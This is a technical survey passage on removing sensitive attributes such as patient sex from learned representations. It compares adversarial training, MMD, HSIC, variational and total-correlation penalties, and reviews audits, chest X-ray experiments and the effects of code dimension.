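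Rescaling a code can defeat the adversary without removing any information. Suppose the code z is a single number, 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and the adversary estimates the probability that a patient is female as σ(wz + b), with w = 1 and b = 0.01. Its bound on I(z;c) is 0.38 nats. If the encoder then divides its outputs by 1,000 while w and b stay the same, the adversary's estimates become 0.503 for women and 0.502 for men. It classifies everyone as female, and its bound falls to 0.0005 nats. But z still determines sex, so I(z;c) is still 0.69 nats.

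The adversary could recover by increasing w, but the gradient for w is now about 1,000 times smaller, and w has to reach a value 1,000 times larger. Starting from w = 0 and b = 0, with a learning rate of 0.1, plain gradient descent needs about nine million steps before the classifier gives the correct sex a probability of 60%. Multiplying the codes by 1,000 first reduces this to nine steps. Adam, the optimiser that Gupta and colleagues used, adjusts for the size of the gradient, which reduces the difference in steps from a factor of a million to roughly a thousand.

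The best possible adversary doesn't have this difficulty, because its answer can change completely over an arbitrarily small distance.

However, scale cannot be the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues got nearly the same results when they trained the adversary with batch normalisation, which standardises its inputs over each batch. They conclude that adversarial methods may only hide the information. Another possible reason is that the adversary lagged behind the encoder, since in the maximum-entropy runs they updated it only once per encoder update.

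Hiding c at a tiny scale works only if the codes are exact. If the hospital rounded them to two decimal places, 0.001 and −0.001 would both become 0, and the information about sex would be gone. If it added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best possible probe would be right 50.4% of the time, unless it could average many noisy codes of the same patient.

### A hundred training runs

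Balunović and colleagues see two problems with adversarial training. The adversary comes from a limited family of networks, and the minimax game is non-convex, with saddle points that usually keep training from reaching the optimum. They tested adversarial training on their two-dimensional toy example, in which a simple reflection hides the group perfectly. Over 100 random seeds, the share of points whose group could be recovered afterward was unstable and rarely near 50%. Their normalizing flows reliably brought it near 50%.

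The test shows that training often fails to find a solution even in two dimensions. It is weaker evidence about beaten adversaries, because it measures how often the codes leak information but not how often the training adversary failed to detect the leak.

### The 2024 audit

In 2024, Cerrato and colleagues ran a much larger test of eight methods on six datasets: Adult, German credit records, criminal records, a bank's marketing data, and census data from Alaska and from Hawaii. They chose the two states because nonlinear classifiers predicted race there much better than linear ones, which should make information about race harder to remove.

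For each method and dataset, they drew 15 random splits into training and test data. On each split they tried 100 hyperparameter settings with threefold cross-validation, and then retrained the best one with 11 different values of γ, using the loss

(1 − γ) × task loss + γ × penalty on c

This took about 225,000 model fits. They then ran an automated machine learning program on the frozen codes. The program, which picks the preprocessing, the type of classifier and its settings, made about 110,000 fits, or around 14 for each set of codes.

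| Method | How it limits c | Codes | Probe at high γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | adversary | exact | well above chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD | exact | well above chance |
| Fair clusters (2013) | equal use of clusters by both groups | exact | well above chance |
| Normalizing flow | moves c into one coordinate and sets it to zero | exact | well above chance |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | MMD and compression | noisy | near chance |
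| Moyer and colleagues' penalty | compression | noisy | near chance |
| Binary neurons | mutual information | binary, random | near chance |
| Binary neurons without randomness | mutual information | quantised | near chance |

The fair clusters were random and discrete in the original 2013 design, but the software that Cerrato and colleagues used returned continuous codes without noise.

The methods' decisions differed much less in fairness. On the criminal records, the gradient-reversal network made mostly fair decisions at high γ, yet the probe could still recover ethnicity from its codes, so a regulator who checked only the decisions would have missed this. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that when c and y are correlated, a weak final classifier can look fair because it predicts little.

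### Which networks are one-to-one

Cerrato and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem. If a network adds no noise and its activation function never maps two numbers to the same value, then

I(z;c) = I(x;c)

at every layer, so training cannot remove anything. The proof uses the fact that a one-to-one recoding never removes information.

But a one-to-one activation function does not make the network one-to-one. If all the weights in a layer are zero, every patient gets the same code and I(z;c) is 0, whatever the activation. Cerrato and colleagues assume in their proof that each layer is one-to-one, and they state that this holds even when the code has fewer dimensions than the input. It does not hold for inputs that fill a continuous space, because a linear layer that turns 100 numbers into 30 has at least 70 independent directions along which the input can change without changing the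 code.

The theorem better describes categorical data, or any finite set of records. In such data, two records share a code only if they differ exactly along a direction that has no effect on the code, and gradient descent seldom produces such an exact alignment.

The theorem covers leaky ReLU, which only shrinks negative numbers, but not ReLU, the most common activation function, because ReLU turns every negative number into 0. Cerrato and colleagues also audited a ReLU version of the gradient-reversal network. It leaked too, and the leakage changed little as γ increased, so the one-to-one property cannot be the only reason the adversarial codes leaked.

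Computers also store numbers with finite precision, so different inputs can end up with the same code. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example, the tanh function returns exactly 1 for any input above about 9. Coarse quantisation is designed to merge inputs, but ordinary rounding rarely forces two patients to share a code, because a 32-bit number can take about four billion values.

On a finite dataset, I(z;c) changes only when codes merge or separate, so it is a step function of the network's weights and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An adversary's loss is smooth, so the encoder can optimise it, but the encoder can do so without merging any codes. In the one-number example, the adversary's bound fell from 0.38 nats to almost nothing even though no codes merged.

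Even where the theorem applies, it describes what an ideal classifier could recover. An encrypted file contains all the information in the original, but nobody can read it without the key. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that a real classifier may do worse on z than on x as the two groups' codes move closer together. A probe must also work on new patients. If every record in a dataset is unique, a lookup table can give the sex of everyone in it but is useless for anyone else. We therefore cannot use the theorem to predict how much a realistic probe will find. The audit is more worrying for the hospital because it recovered c with off-the-shelf software.

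The theorem also assumes that the encoder takes only x as input, so it does not cover Balunović and colleagues' pair of one-to-one encoders, one for each group.

### Noise or the training loss

The audit doesn't show that adversarial training is worse than a variational penalty. Its only adversarial method produced exact codes and both variational methods produced noisy ones, so either the loss or the noise could explain the difference. Of the two methods with an MMD penalty, only the one with exact codes leaked, which suggests that the noise is responsible. However, the one with noisy codes, the Variational Fair Autoencoder, also compresses its codes and gives c to both its encoder and its decoder. The binary neurons show that noise isn't necessary if the codes are coarse enough.

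Tuning may also have affected the results. Cerrato and colleagues chose the hyperparameters for task performance at γ = 0, with the penalty switched off, and used them for all other values of γ. This particularly disadvantages adversarial training, because its success depends on learning speeds and on how gradually the adversary's weight increases.

Exact codes can also do better than the audit suggests. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. have since used HSIC penalties and encoders that add no noise to reduce probes to near-chance performance on several datasets, although some dependence on c remained.

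Gupta and colleagues' comparison has the same confound, with one exception. They scored each method on the range of trade-offs it offered between accuracy and fairness, where 1 is the best possible score. On Adult, the three adversarial methods with exact codes scored between 0.087 and 0.155, Moyer and colleagues' penalty scored 0.182, and Gupta and colleagues' own method scored 0.307. The exception, a method by Jiaming Song and others that combines an adversary with noisy, compressed codes, scored 0.251. A system with an adversary can therefore outscore a purely variational one, though this doesn't show how much the adversary contributed.

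The scores also depended on the classifier that used the codes. Madras and colleagues' method scored 0.264 with a support vector machine and 0.089 with a random forest. Gupta and colleagues present this sensitivity as a weakness of adversarial methods, but the score for Moyer and colleagues' non-adversarial penalty also varied, from 0.105 to 0.218. The score for Gupta and colleagues' own method varied less, from 0.246 to 0.327.

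### Stronger adversaries

The obvious response to these results is to train the adversary harder, or to train several different adversaries so that the encoder has to defeat them all. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) tried the first approach. Its model predicts the age of mice from gene expression, and the encoder is supposed to remove information about sex, tissue, sequencing platform and source study. In each training step, the adversary was updated five times and the encoder received two adversarial updates. The adversary also had batch normalisation and a separate output branch for each variable.

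A logistic regression trained on the trained encoder's codes still predicted all four variables better than it did with shuffled labels, even though the adversary had appeared beaten during training. The adversary's loss had risen and then levelled off, and its predictions had become less correlated with the true values. Leakage mostly fell as the adversary's weight increased, but not steadily, and it never disappeared.

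The paper offers two explanations for the leakage: the adversary's limited capacity and the links between the unwanted variables and age. Because of such links, the codes of any accurate age predictor would contain some information about those variables. Limited capacity is a less convincing explanation, because a deep network can represent anything that a logistic regression can. It seems more likely that the adversary was still adapting to a changing encoder, whereas the logistic regression could be trained for as long as needed on fixed codes. The paper notes that Elazar and Goldberg had reported similar leakage from text representations, even after strengthening the adversarial training.

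Adversarial training did worse in Sun and colleagues' chest X-ray experiments, also from 2026, where the standard version barely lowered the probe's accuracy in predicting sex.

### Adversaries as auditors

Another reply is to test the finished codes with a new adversary instead of relying on the training adversary as evidence. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) turns this into a formal procedure. The user chooses the largest acceptable gap in positive rates between groups and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. The method sets aside part of the training set (10% in the experiments) and trains a variational autoencoder on the rest. This training also uses an adversary to steer the encoder towards codes that are likely to pass the test.

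The method then freezes the encoder, trains a separate adversary to predict c, and measures that adversary's gap on the held-out data. It uses a t-test to compute an upper confidence limit on the gap. If the limit is below the user's threshold, the method releases the encoder. If not, it reports that it found no solution. It does not try another encoder on the same held-out data, because after enough attempts one could pass by luck.

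With an accepted risk of 10%, the method stayed within the threshold in at least 90% of runs on all three datasets, and it returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. The methods of Madras et al., Moyer et al. and Gupta et al. exceeded the threshold more often when the downstream task was to predict c itself. The paper attributes this to overfitting, since these methods estimate their limits on the training data. A theoretical upper bound on I(z;c) is therefore not enough if the estimate of it does not hold for new people.

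The certificate's confidence level accounts for sampling error, but the proof assumes that the certifying adversary is the best possible one. That assumption could fail under rescaling or with a different type of probe, such as the support vector machine that recovered information from Akbari and colleagues' codes when neural networks could not.

The paper also reports an attempt to drop the assumption by using an upper bound on mutual information based on Gupta and colleagues' theorem, but the bound was too loose to leave useful codes. Some of this looseness comes from an unnecessary factor of two in the theorem. The adversarial version also performed poorly under strict requirements. When the gap on Adult had to be at most 3.5 percentage points with 99% confidence, it either found no solution or produced codes that predicted income with an AUROC of at most 0.59.

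FARE, a 2023 method included in the comparison, needs no assumption about the adversary because its codes can take only a finite number of values. The hospital can count how many women and men receive each code, and those counts determine the best adversary, up to sampling error. FARE stayed within the threshold in these experiments, but the gaps it could certify were often several times larger than the target.

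### An experiment that could settle it

To separate the effect of the training loss from that of the type of code, researchers would have to vary both. They could train the same encoder with an adversary, with a kernel penalty and with a variational bound, and try each loss with exact, noisy and quantised codes. They would have to leave out the variational bound with exact continuous codes, because the bound is generally infinite for them. Every other combination would need the same amount of tuning, both for removing c and for the task, and researchers would have to compare the results at equal task accuracy with standardised codes.

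Cerrato and colleagues recommend testing on data with known distributions, such as data from particle physics, where theory describes some of the measurements well. Simulated data would be simpler still. With known densities and a code of two or three numbers, researchers could calculate I(z;c) numerically instead of inferring it from probes. If adversarial training with noisy codes leaked no more than a variational penalty with the same amount of noise, exact codes would probably explain the leakage in the 2024 audit; if it leaked more, the adversary would be the cause. Comparing the adversary's final bound with the calculated I(z;c) over a few hundred seeds would also show how often c is gone when the adversary is beaten.

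## Why adversarial training can break down as dimension grows

"High-dimensional" can refer to the size of the input, the size of the code, or the number of values the attribute c can take. A 256-by-256-pixel X-ray has an input dimension of 65,536. Its code might have 30 dimensions, as in Moyer and colleagues' experiments, or 1,024, as in the features produced by the widely used image network DenseNet-121. The attribute c has two values if it is sex, and a hundred if it records which of a hundred scanners made the image.

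The adversary receives only the code, so the size of the input affects it indirectly. Repeating pixels to make every X-ray four times as wide and four times as high would give the input 16 times as many numbers but no new information about the patient. X-rays taken at a higher resolution add cues to sex, such as fine differences in bone or breast tissue. They also usually need a larger encoder, which has more ways to carry those cues into the code.

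The size of the code matters directly because weak cues add up across coordinates. Suppose women's codes average a tenth of a within-sex standard deviation higher than men's in every coordinate. If the coordinates are normally distributed and independent within each sex, the best possible adversary performs as follows.

| Coordinates in the code | Best possible accuracy for sex |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
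| 100 | 69% |
| 1,024 | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% |

The evidence on the number of values of c is harder to interpret. Roy and Boddeti tried to hide the exact class of small photographs while keeping a broader category. One dataset had ten classes, such as dog and truck, in two categories, and the other had a hundred classes in twenty categories. The second task was much harder, with more leakage and lower accuracy on the category, but its categories also reveal more about the class relative to chance. An observer who knows only the category can guess the class correctly 20% of the time on either dataset, which is twice the chance rate with ten classes and twenty times the chance rate with a hundred. Roy and Boddeti's ideal of perfect accuracy on the category with only chance accuracy on the class was therefore impossible on both datasets.

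### An adversary that lags behind

The reversed gradient is the gradient of λ I(z;c) only while the adversary is optimal for the current codes. An out-of-date adversary can push the encoder the wrong way. Suppose women's codes used to be negative and men's positive, so the adversary learned to estimate the probability that a patient is female as σ(−z). The encoder has since moved the women's codes to 0.2 and the men's to −0.2, so the adversary now assigns each woman a 45% probability of being female. To raise the adversary's loss, the encoder moves the women's codes up and the men's down, which pushes the groups further apart.

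In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), Elazar and Goldberg trained a text encoder against an adversary for 50 passes through the data, after which the adversary predicted the demographic attribute with 49.0% accuracy. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained on the final codes for the same data, reached 56.0%. Since the two networks had the same capacity, the gap shows that the adversary was not optimal for the final codes. Adversarial training had still removed some demographic information, because classifiers were more accurate on codes from an encoder trained without an adversary.

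A larger code can make the lag worse. Under plain gradient descent, the adversary learns its weight along each direction at a rate proportional to the square of the code's spread in that direction. If the code varies ten times less in one direction than in another, the adversary takes about a hundred times longer to learn that weight. A code with a thousand coordinates is likely to have many of these low-spread directions, and the encoder can change the code along all of them at every step.

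Even with one weight each, two networks that learn at the same time may never settle. Take the game f = ab, in which the encoder chooses a to make f small and the adversary chooses b to make f large. The equilibrium is a = b = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the simultaneous updates are

a ← a − 0.1b

b ← b + 0.1a

Each step multiplies a² + b² by 1.01, so after 1,000 steps the distance from the equilibrium is about 145 times larger. If the players take turns, so that the adversary responds to the new value of a, the distance stops growing, but a and b circle the equilibrium forever.

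The outward spiral gets faster when the two players affect each other more strongly, but higher dimension alone does not speed it up. A hundred independent copies of the game spiral outwards at the same rate as one. In the game f = 3ab, where the interaction is stronger, the distance grows by a factor of more than 10¹⁸ over the same 1,000 steps. A larger code does harm if it strengthens these interactions, because a step size that suits most of the code may then be far too large for a few directions.

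Roy and Boddeti studied a game with three weights, one each for the encoder, the adversary and the task classifier. With the task classifier's weight at zero, the encoder and adversary weights rotated around the equilibrium without reaching it under the standard reversed loss, but converged under the maximum-entropy loss. When the adversary squared the code, the weights converged under both losses, so the advantage depended on the adversary's form. Every input in this game was identical, so there was no information about c to remove, and the result concerns only the training dynamics.

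Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, warn that cycles can appear whatever the adversary's capacity, and that training it to convergence before every encoder step does not prevent them. An example is the game f = ab, where the encoder controls a and the adversary controls b, which must stay between −1 and 1. The adversary's best response is 1 when a is positive and −1 when a is negative. An encoder with a step size of 0.1 ends up jumping back and forth across zero, within 0.1 of the equilibrium. In this game, full training makes the cycle small but doesn't remove it.

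Kehrenberg and colleagues add that a neural network is sensitive to the order of its inputs as well as their values, so an encoder can evade the adversary by rearranging information without removing it from the code.

### When the groups' codes do not overlap

Training the adversary to convergence can also leave the encoder with nothing to learn from. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, studied systems in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The discriminator is an adversary, and c is whether an image is real or generated.

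They proved that if real and generated images occupy separate regions, there is a perfect discriminator that outputs exactly 1 throughout one region and exactly 0 throughout the other. Moving a generated image slightly does not change the output, so the gradient is zero. A real discriminator only approximates this one. If its output and slope are within ε of the perfect ones, the generator's gradient is smaller than

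M ε/(1 − ε)

where M limits how strongly the images respond to the generator's parameters. With ε = 0.01, the gradient is at most about 0.01M, and it keeps shrinking as the discriminator improves.

High dimension makes it more likely that the groups do not overlap. Two curves in a plane often cross, but only at isolated points, and two curves in three-dimensional space usually don't meet. Arjovsky and Bottou extend their proof to any two surfaces with fewer dimensions than the space around them, unless the surfaces line up exactly, which a tiny random shift would prevent. *Kernel-Guided Training of Implicit Generative Models with Stability Guarantees* (2019) adds that surfaces with fewer dimensions are easier to tell apart, so in three dimensions a discriminator can separate two lines more easily than two planes.

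Suppose X-rays vary in 50 independent ways within each sex, and the encoder adds no noise. In a code of 1,024 numbers, the women's codes then lie on a surface of at most 50 dimensions, and so do the men's. Unless the encoder aligns the two surfaces, an adversary can exist that tells the sexes apart perfectly. In a code of 30 numbers, each group's codes can fill the space, and the two groups can overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou also proved that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two misaligned surfaces is always ln 2, however close they are. For a balanced binary c, this divergence equals the mutual information I(z;c), so moving the surfaces closer together does not reduce it.

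However, an encoder controls the codes of both groups, whereas a generator cannot change the real images. The encoder can line up the two sets of codes by ignoring the features that distinguish the groups, so the theorem does not mean that training must fail.

It does explain why an adversary can be too good, as Edwards and Storkey warned. Lample and colleagues used a loss that keeps the gradient large, but Arjovsky and Bottou report that a similar change to the loss made image generators "massively unstable".

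Adding noise has better theoretical support. *A Chronological Survey of Theoretical Advancements in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2023) explains that noise can make two nearby distributions overlap almost completely, and that a discriminator trained on them provides smooth, useful gradients. If two groups' codes lie 0.1 apart and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the best adversary still tells them apart almost perfectly, but a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces its accuracy to 69%. The only adversarial method in Cerrato and colleagues' audit used an encoder without noise, so vanishing gradients may have contributed to its leakage.

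### Memorised records and redundant cues

A linear adversary for a code of 1,024 numbers has 1,025 weights, including a constant. With only 1,000 records, it can almost always fit any assignment of sexes to them, even a random one. A counting theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 shows that it can still fit half of all possible assignments for 2,050 records, but almost none for 100,000.

An adversary that has memorised its records gives the encoder a poor signal. The encoder moves individual patients' codes to disrupt the memorised pattern, which need not bring women's and men's codes closer together. The adversary may also do no better than chance on new patients, and a researcher could mistake this for successful removal of information about sex. This is a danger mainly in small scientific studies or for rare diseases. A linear adversary could not memorise a large X-ray collection,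 although a deep one might.

Redundant cues are a problem even with unlimited data. Suppose a code has two coordinates that each reveal sex exactly. The first is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the second is 0.1 for women and −0.1 for men. A logistic adversary that starts with zero weights learns weights proportional to the cues' sizes, so 99% of its evidence comes from the first. The reversed gradient is then ten times larger for the first coordinate than for the second. Removing the first cue leaves I(z;c) at 0.69 nats, because the second still reveals sex exactly. The adversary must then rely on the second cue, and the encoder may bring the first one back while the adversary is adjusting.

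Some researchers try to avoid this by reserving part of the code for c, hoping that information about c will move there from the rest of the code. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed, because c often has many indicators and the reserved part can predict c perfectly without containing all of them. X-rays probably contain many indicators of race, since Gichoya and colleagues could not trace their models' predictions to any single one.

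### Chest X-rays

In September 2026, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues published *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, which includes a direct test on X-rays. They used the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues to try to remove information about sex from classifiers trained on CheXpert, with eight adversary strengths and five random seeds. Probes still identified sex with an average AUROC of 0.950 in the classifiers for edema (fluid in the lungs) and 0.947 in those for an enlarged heart. Giving the adversary the diagnosis as well barely changed these averages (0.952 and 0.944).

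With ordinary training, the probes scored 0.978, but this baseline is approximate because it comes from separate runs with three seeds. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both sexes, a fall from 0.978 to 0.950 lowers the best accuracy from about 92% to 88%. Diagnostic AUROC was roughly 0.84, about the same as with ordinary training. Sun and colleagues' standard adversary had a similarly small effect on the same X-ray collection.

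Parikh and colleagues also ran an exploratory comparison of 51 configurations for edema, with one seed each. The table shows some of them, and its ranges cover the different settings of each method.

| Method | Settings | AUROC for edema | Probe AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 0.840 | 0.961 |
| Compression, no penalty on sex | 3 | 0.833 | 0.554–0.803 |
| Ensemble of adversaries | 3 | 0.812–0.828 | 0.521–0.771 |
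| MMD | 5 | 0.802–0.819 | 0.514–0.650 |
| HSIC | 5 | 0.774–0.818 | 0.521–0.619 |
| Noisy bottleneck with MMD | 3 | 0.804–0.806 | 0.502–0.536 |
| Normalizing flow | 6 | 0.771–0.838 | 0.561–0.854 |
| LEACE | 2 | 0.836–0.838 | 0.962–0.963 |
| Obliviator | 3 | 0.749–0.759 | 0.500–0.514 |

An ensemble of adversaries came close to chance at its strongest setting, so adversarial training does not necessarily fail on images of this size. That setting met the criterion for removal on the test data but not on the development data. Parikh and colleagues tested the ensemble and the single adversary in separate studies, so the number of adversaries may not fully explain the difference.

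The size of the code appears to matter even without an adversary. Only one MMD setting and one HSIC setting met the criterion, and both used two-dimensional codes. Compression alone, with no penalty on sex, brought the probe's AUROC as low as 0.554, so some of the penalties' success may come from the small codes used with them. Parikh and colleagues also tried modifying only the disease score, leaving the underlying network unchanged. The version that did not use the patient's sex scored 0.825 to 0.829 for edema and 0.510 to 0.512 for sex. This would protect a hospital that releases only the score, but developers could not use the score to train classifiers for other diseases.

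The noisy bottleneck appeared to hide patients' sex very well when a probe received one random code per patient, but it failed when the probe received the mean of each patient's code distribution or repeated draws from it. Averaging a hundred draws reduces the sampling noise tenfold. If that noise were the only thing obscuring the difference between the sexes, averaging would raise an AUROC of 0.536 to about 0.82. A hospital that relies on noise can therefore only ever release one randomly drawn code per patient.

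Parikh and colleagues say that the comparison does not show general limitations of the methods. They cannot explain why some methods fail while others succeed, or why removal is easier on some datasets. They also note that a probe at chance does not prove independence. Their main experiments, run with three seeds, used normalizing flows adapted from Balunović and colleagues' method. At the strongest setting, the flows reduced the probe's AUROC to 0.62 for edema and 0.64 for an enlarged heart, while lowering the AUROC for the disease by less than 0.01. The information could therefore be largely removed, but the single adversary had failed to remove it.

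This still does not show that dimension is the cause. X-ray classifiers and census models differ in input size, but also in their encoders and in the number of cues to c. Adversarial training also leaves information about c in the representation on small tabular datasets, where none of the three dimensions is large.

### Studies that vary the size of the code

The closest thing to a controlled test comes from language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Such a model can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone, so researchers train an adversary to make that guess and the encoder to prevent it. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2020) found that a single adversary removed less of this bias as the codes became larger, and that the result also depended on the strength of the classifier. These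 two factors could explain why bias remained after adversarial training in earlier studies, including one with a single adversary and codes of 2,048 numbers. But a larger code also adds weights to the encoder and the adversary, so dimension alone may not explain the effect.

*Adversarial Representation Learning With Closed-Form Solvers* (2021) compared codes of 1 and 128 numbers on 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The task was to detect high cheekbones while hiding whether the person was smiling. Some trade-off was unavoidable because the two attributes have a correlation of 0.45. The one-number code gave a more stable trade-off, and it was large enough because the task has only two possible answers.

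In a second experiment, the task was to detect smiling and the hidden variable was gender, which the paper treats as independent of smiling. Every adversarial method tested hid gender completely without reducing task accuracy. Adversarial training can succeed, at least by this test, on inputs with thousands of pixels. However, a code used only to detect smiling has little need to include gender. A hospital that wants its codes to support many future tasks needs to keep much more information in them.

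No published study seems to vary one of the three dimensions while holding everything else fixed. Researchers could do this with simulated data, for which they can calculate I(z;c). They could enlarge the inputs by repeating pixels, and enlarge the code without adding information by using a fixed rotation to spread 16 encoder outputs over 128 or 1,024 coordinates.

For a linear adversary that starts at zero and is trained by plain gradient descent, the rotation makes no difference. If training still broke down with other adversaries or optimisers, the cause would be the number of coordinates rather than the information in them. Further runs could let the encoder use every coordinate and narrow an earlier layer to keep the encoder's number of weights constant. The number of redundant cues, the number of records and the number of values of c would each need separate runs. Training with a variational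 penalty on the same data would show whether any breakdown is specific to adversarial training.

### Stabilisers and more adversaries

Several standard techniques make adversarial training more reliable. *LeCellModel* (Karin, Bakulin and Yosef, 2026) uses two of them in a model of single cells. The model's encoder turns the activity of 2,000 genes into 256 numbers, and the adversary tries to identify the laboratory batch from them. The adversary's influence grows during training, which Karin and colleagues say is prone to instability. They therefore added spectral normalisation, which limits how steeply the adversary's output can change as the 256 numbers change, and label smoothing, which trains the adversary to be about 90% sure of the correct batch instead of certain.

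Karin and colleagues tested the model on cells from lungs, hearts and pancreases, in collections of 16,382 to 704,296. Without the adversary, the score for how well batches mixed fell from 0.63 to 0.47 for lungs, 0.63 to 0.45 for hearts and 0.64 to 0.37 for pancreases. The score for preserving biological differences also fell, and the total score fell by 0.09 to 0.20. The adversary clearly helped, although the runs without it used only one seed. The researchers did not report runs without the stabilisers, so the contribution of each technique is unknown. The mixing scores also do not show how accurately a new classifier could identify a cell's batch.

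The model could still become unstable. When Karin and colleagues replaced the term that gives the codes a normal distribution, training no longer worked with the usual schedule for the adversary's influence, so they had to reduce that influence.

Spectral normalisation helps with vanishing gradients because it stops the adversary from being almost certain about codes that lie close together. Suppose the adversary outputs σ(s), where the score s can change by at most 1 per unit of distance. For two codes 0.1 apart on either side of the adversary's boundary, the most extreme probabilities would then be about 51% and 49%, which leaves a strong gradient. But an encoder could exploit the same limit by shrinking the codes, a variant of the rescaling problem that Gupta and colleagues found. *LeCellModel* normalises each code before the adversary's first layer, which prevents the encoder from shrinking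 the whole code but not from shrinking one direction relative to the others.

Label smoothing prevents overconfidence but cannot restore a gradient when the groups are completely separate. The adversary can output 90% throughout one region and 10% throughout the other, so the gradient within each region is still zero. Training the adversary for extra steps reduces the lag, but it did not stop the leakage in the model that predicts the age of mice.

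Kehrenberg and colleagues used an invertible network as the encoder and trained it to gather information about c in a small part of the code. Setting that part to zero and running the network backwards gives an image that people can inspect for traces of c. For a colour photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, the whole code has 12,288 numbers. One adversary was enough for the Adult census data, but images needed several at once. They used five for coloured digits, with a 20% chance of resetting each one to random weights after each pass through the data, and ten for faces, with a 33% chance.

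Kehrenberg and colleagues then trained classifiers to detect smiles in photographs where smiling and gender were perfectly correlated, and tested them on photographs where the two were not. An ordinary classifier was right 61% of the time. With the adversarially trained encoder, which had learned from a separate set of photographs without this correlation, accuracy rose to 83%. This shows that adversarial training can be useful with thousands of coordinates. However, they measured the gap in positive predictions between women and men and did not probe the codes for gender, so the result does not show how much information about gender remained.

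Ensembles also helped with sentence pairs. In the 2020 language study, a single adversary improved accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points over thirteen test sets, and an ensemble improved it by 2.5 points, though two of the test sets supplied most of both gains. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) found that different random starting weights do not make the members of an ensemble different enough, so it trains them to rely on different features. The adversarial methods in that study greatly reduced leakage from the model's final predictions but did little about linear leakage from its hidden representation, which is the leakage that matters for a hospital that releases codes.

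The best-known evidence that adversarial training can work in high dimensions comes from image generators. Nvidia's 2018 StyleGAN produces faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or more than three million numbers. But a generator succeeds if people find its images convincing, even if a discriminator can still detect them. Arjovsky and Bottou trained a generator for 25 passes through the data, until its images were "remarkably good", then froze it and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero. In some of their tests, which also included generators at earlier stages of training, accuracy reached 100% in fewer than 50 steps. This matters more for invariant representations, because a hospital that uses codes to hide patients' sex has failed if a developer can train an equally good classifier to recover it.

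## Total correlation penalties and their biased estimators

The variational penalties described so far limit how much information a code holds, and a related family limits how strongly the code's coordinates depend on one another. If one coordinate held a patient's sex and the others were independent of it, the hospital could delete that coordinate and release the rest. Total correlation, the usual measure of this dependence, is so hard to estimate that some variational methods again rely on training an adversary.

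Total correlation is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the coordinates and the product of their separate distributions:

TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ Π q(z_j)) = Σ H(z_j) − H(z)

Total correlation is zero exactly when all the coordinates are independent, and for two coordinates it equals their mutual information. Suppose three binary coordinates all encode the same yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely. Each coordinate has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the three entropies sum to 2.08 nats. The whole code also has an entropy of 0.69 nats, so TC(z) = 2.08 − 0.69 = 1.39 nats.

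### Three parts of the KL term

The training objective of a variational autoencoder already contains total correlation, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) show in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. If the prior treats the coordinates as independent, as a standard normal distribution does, then

ln [q(z|x)/p(z)] = ln [q(z|x)/q(z)] + ln [q(z)/Π q(z_j)] + Σ ln [q(z_j)/p(z_j)]

because the added densities cancel. Averaging over inputs and codes gives

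E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x;z) + TC(z) + Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

The last term measures how far each coordinate's overall distribution is from its prior.

A beta-VAE multiplies all three terms by β. Two codes with two coordinates each illustrate the effect. In both codes, the mean of each coordinate has variance 0.9 across patients, and the encoder adds noise with variance 0.1. The first code stores the same measurement twice, and the second stores two independent measurements. If everything is normally distributed, the terms are as follows.

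| | I(x;z) | TC(z) | Per-coordinate terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same measurement twice | 1.47 | 0.83 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Two independent measurements | 2.30 | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |

With β = 4, a beta-VAE penalises each code by 9.2 nats, although the second is more informative and has no redundancy. Chen and colleagues' beta-TCVAE applies β only to the total correlation, so it penalises the first code by 4.8 nats and the second by 2.3.

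FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih introduced in *Disentangling by Factorising*, subtracts γ TC(z) from the ordinary objective. This matches the beta-TCVAE objective when β = 1 + γ, but the two methods estimate total correlation differently. Both aim for disentangled codes, in which each coordinate corresponds to one factor, such as size or position. On 737,280 images of simple shapes, FactorVAE scored about 0.82 on Kim and Mnih's disentanglement measure, compared with 0.73 for a beta-VAE with a similar reconstruction error.

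### Total correlation and the variable c

Neither objective includes c. Treating c as one more coordinate of the code gives

TC(z,c) = Σ H(z_j) + H(c) − H(z,c) = TC(z) + I(z;c)

so the encoder can reduce TC(z) to zero without touching I(z;c). Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for women and 0 for men, and the others are independent of sex and of one another. Then TC(z) is 0, but the code determines sex and I(z;c) is 0.69 nats. A disentangling method would count this as a success if sex is one of the factors in the data. Conversely, a code that repeats the state of a lung in ten coordinates has a high total correlation but may reveal nothing about sex.

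A total correlation penalty can therefore help with invariance only if the user knows which coordinate holds c. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019) use labels to arrange this in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*. Their model, FFVAE, adds a coordinate b_j to the code for each sensitive variable c_j, and it maximises

E[ln p(x|z,b) + α ln p(c|b)] − γ KL(q(z,b) ‖ q(z) Π q(b_j)) − KL(q(z,b|x) ‖ p(z,b))

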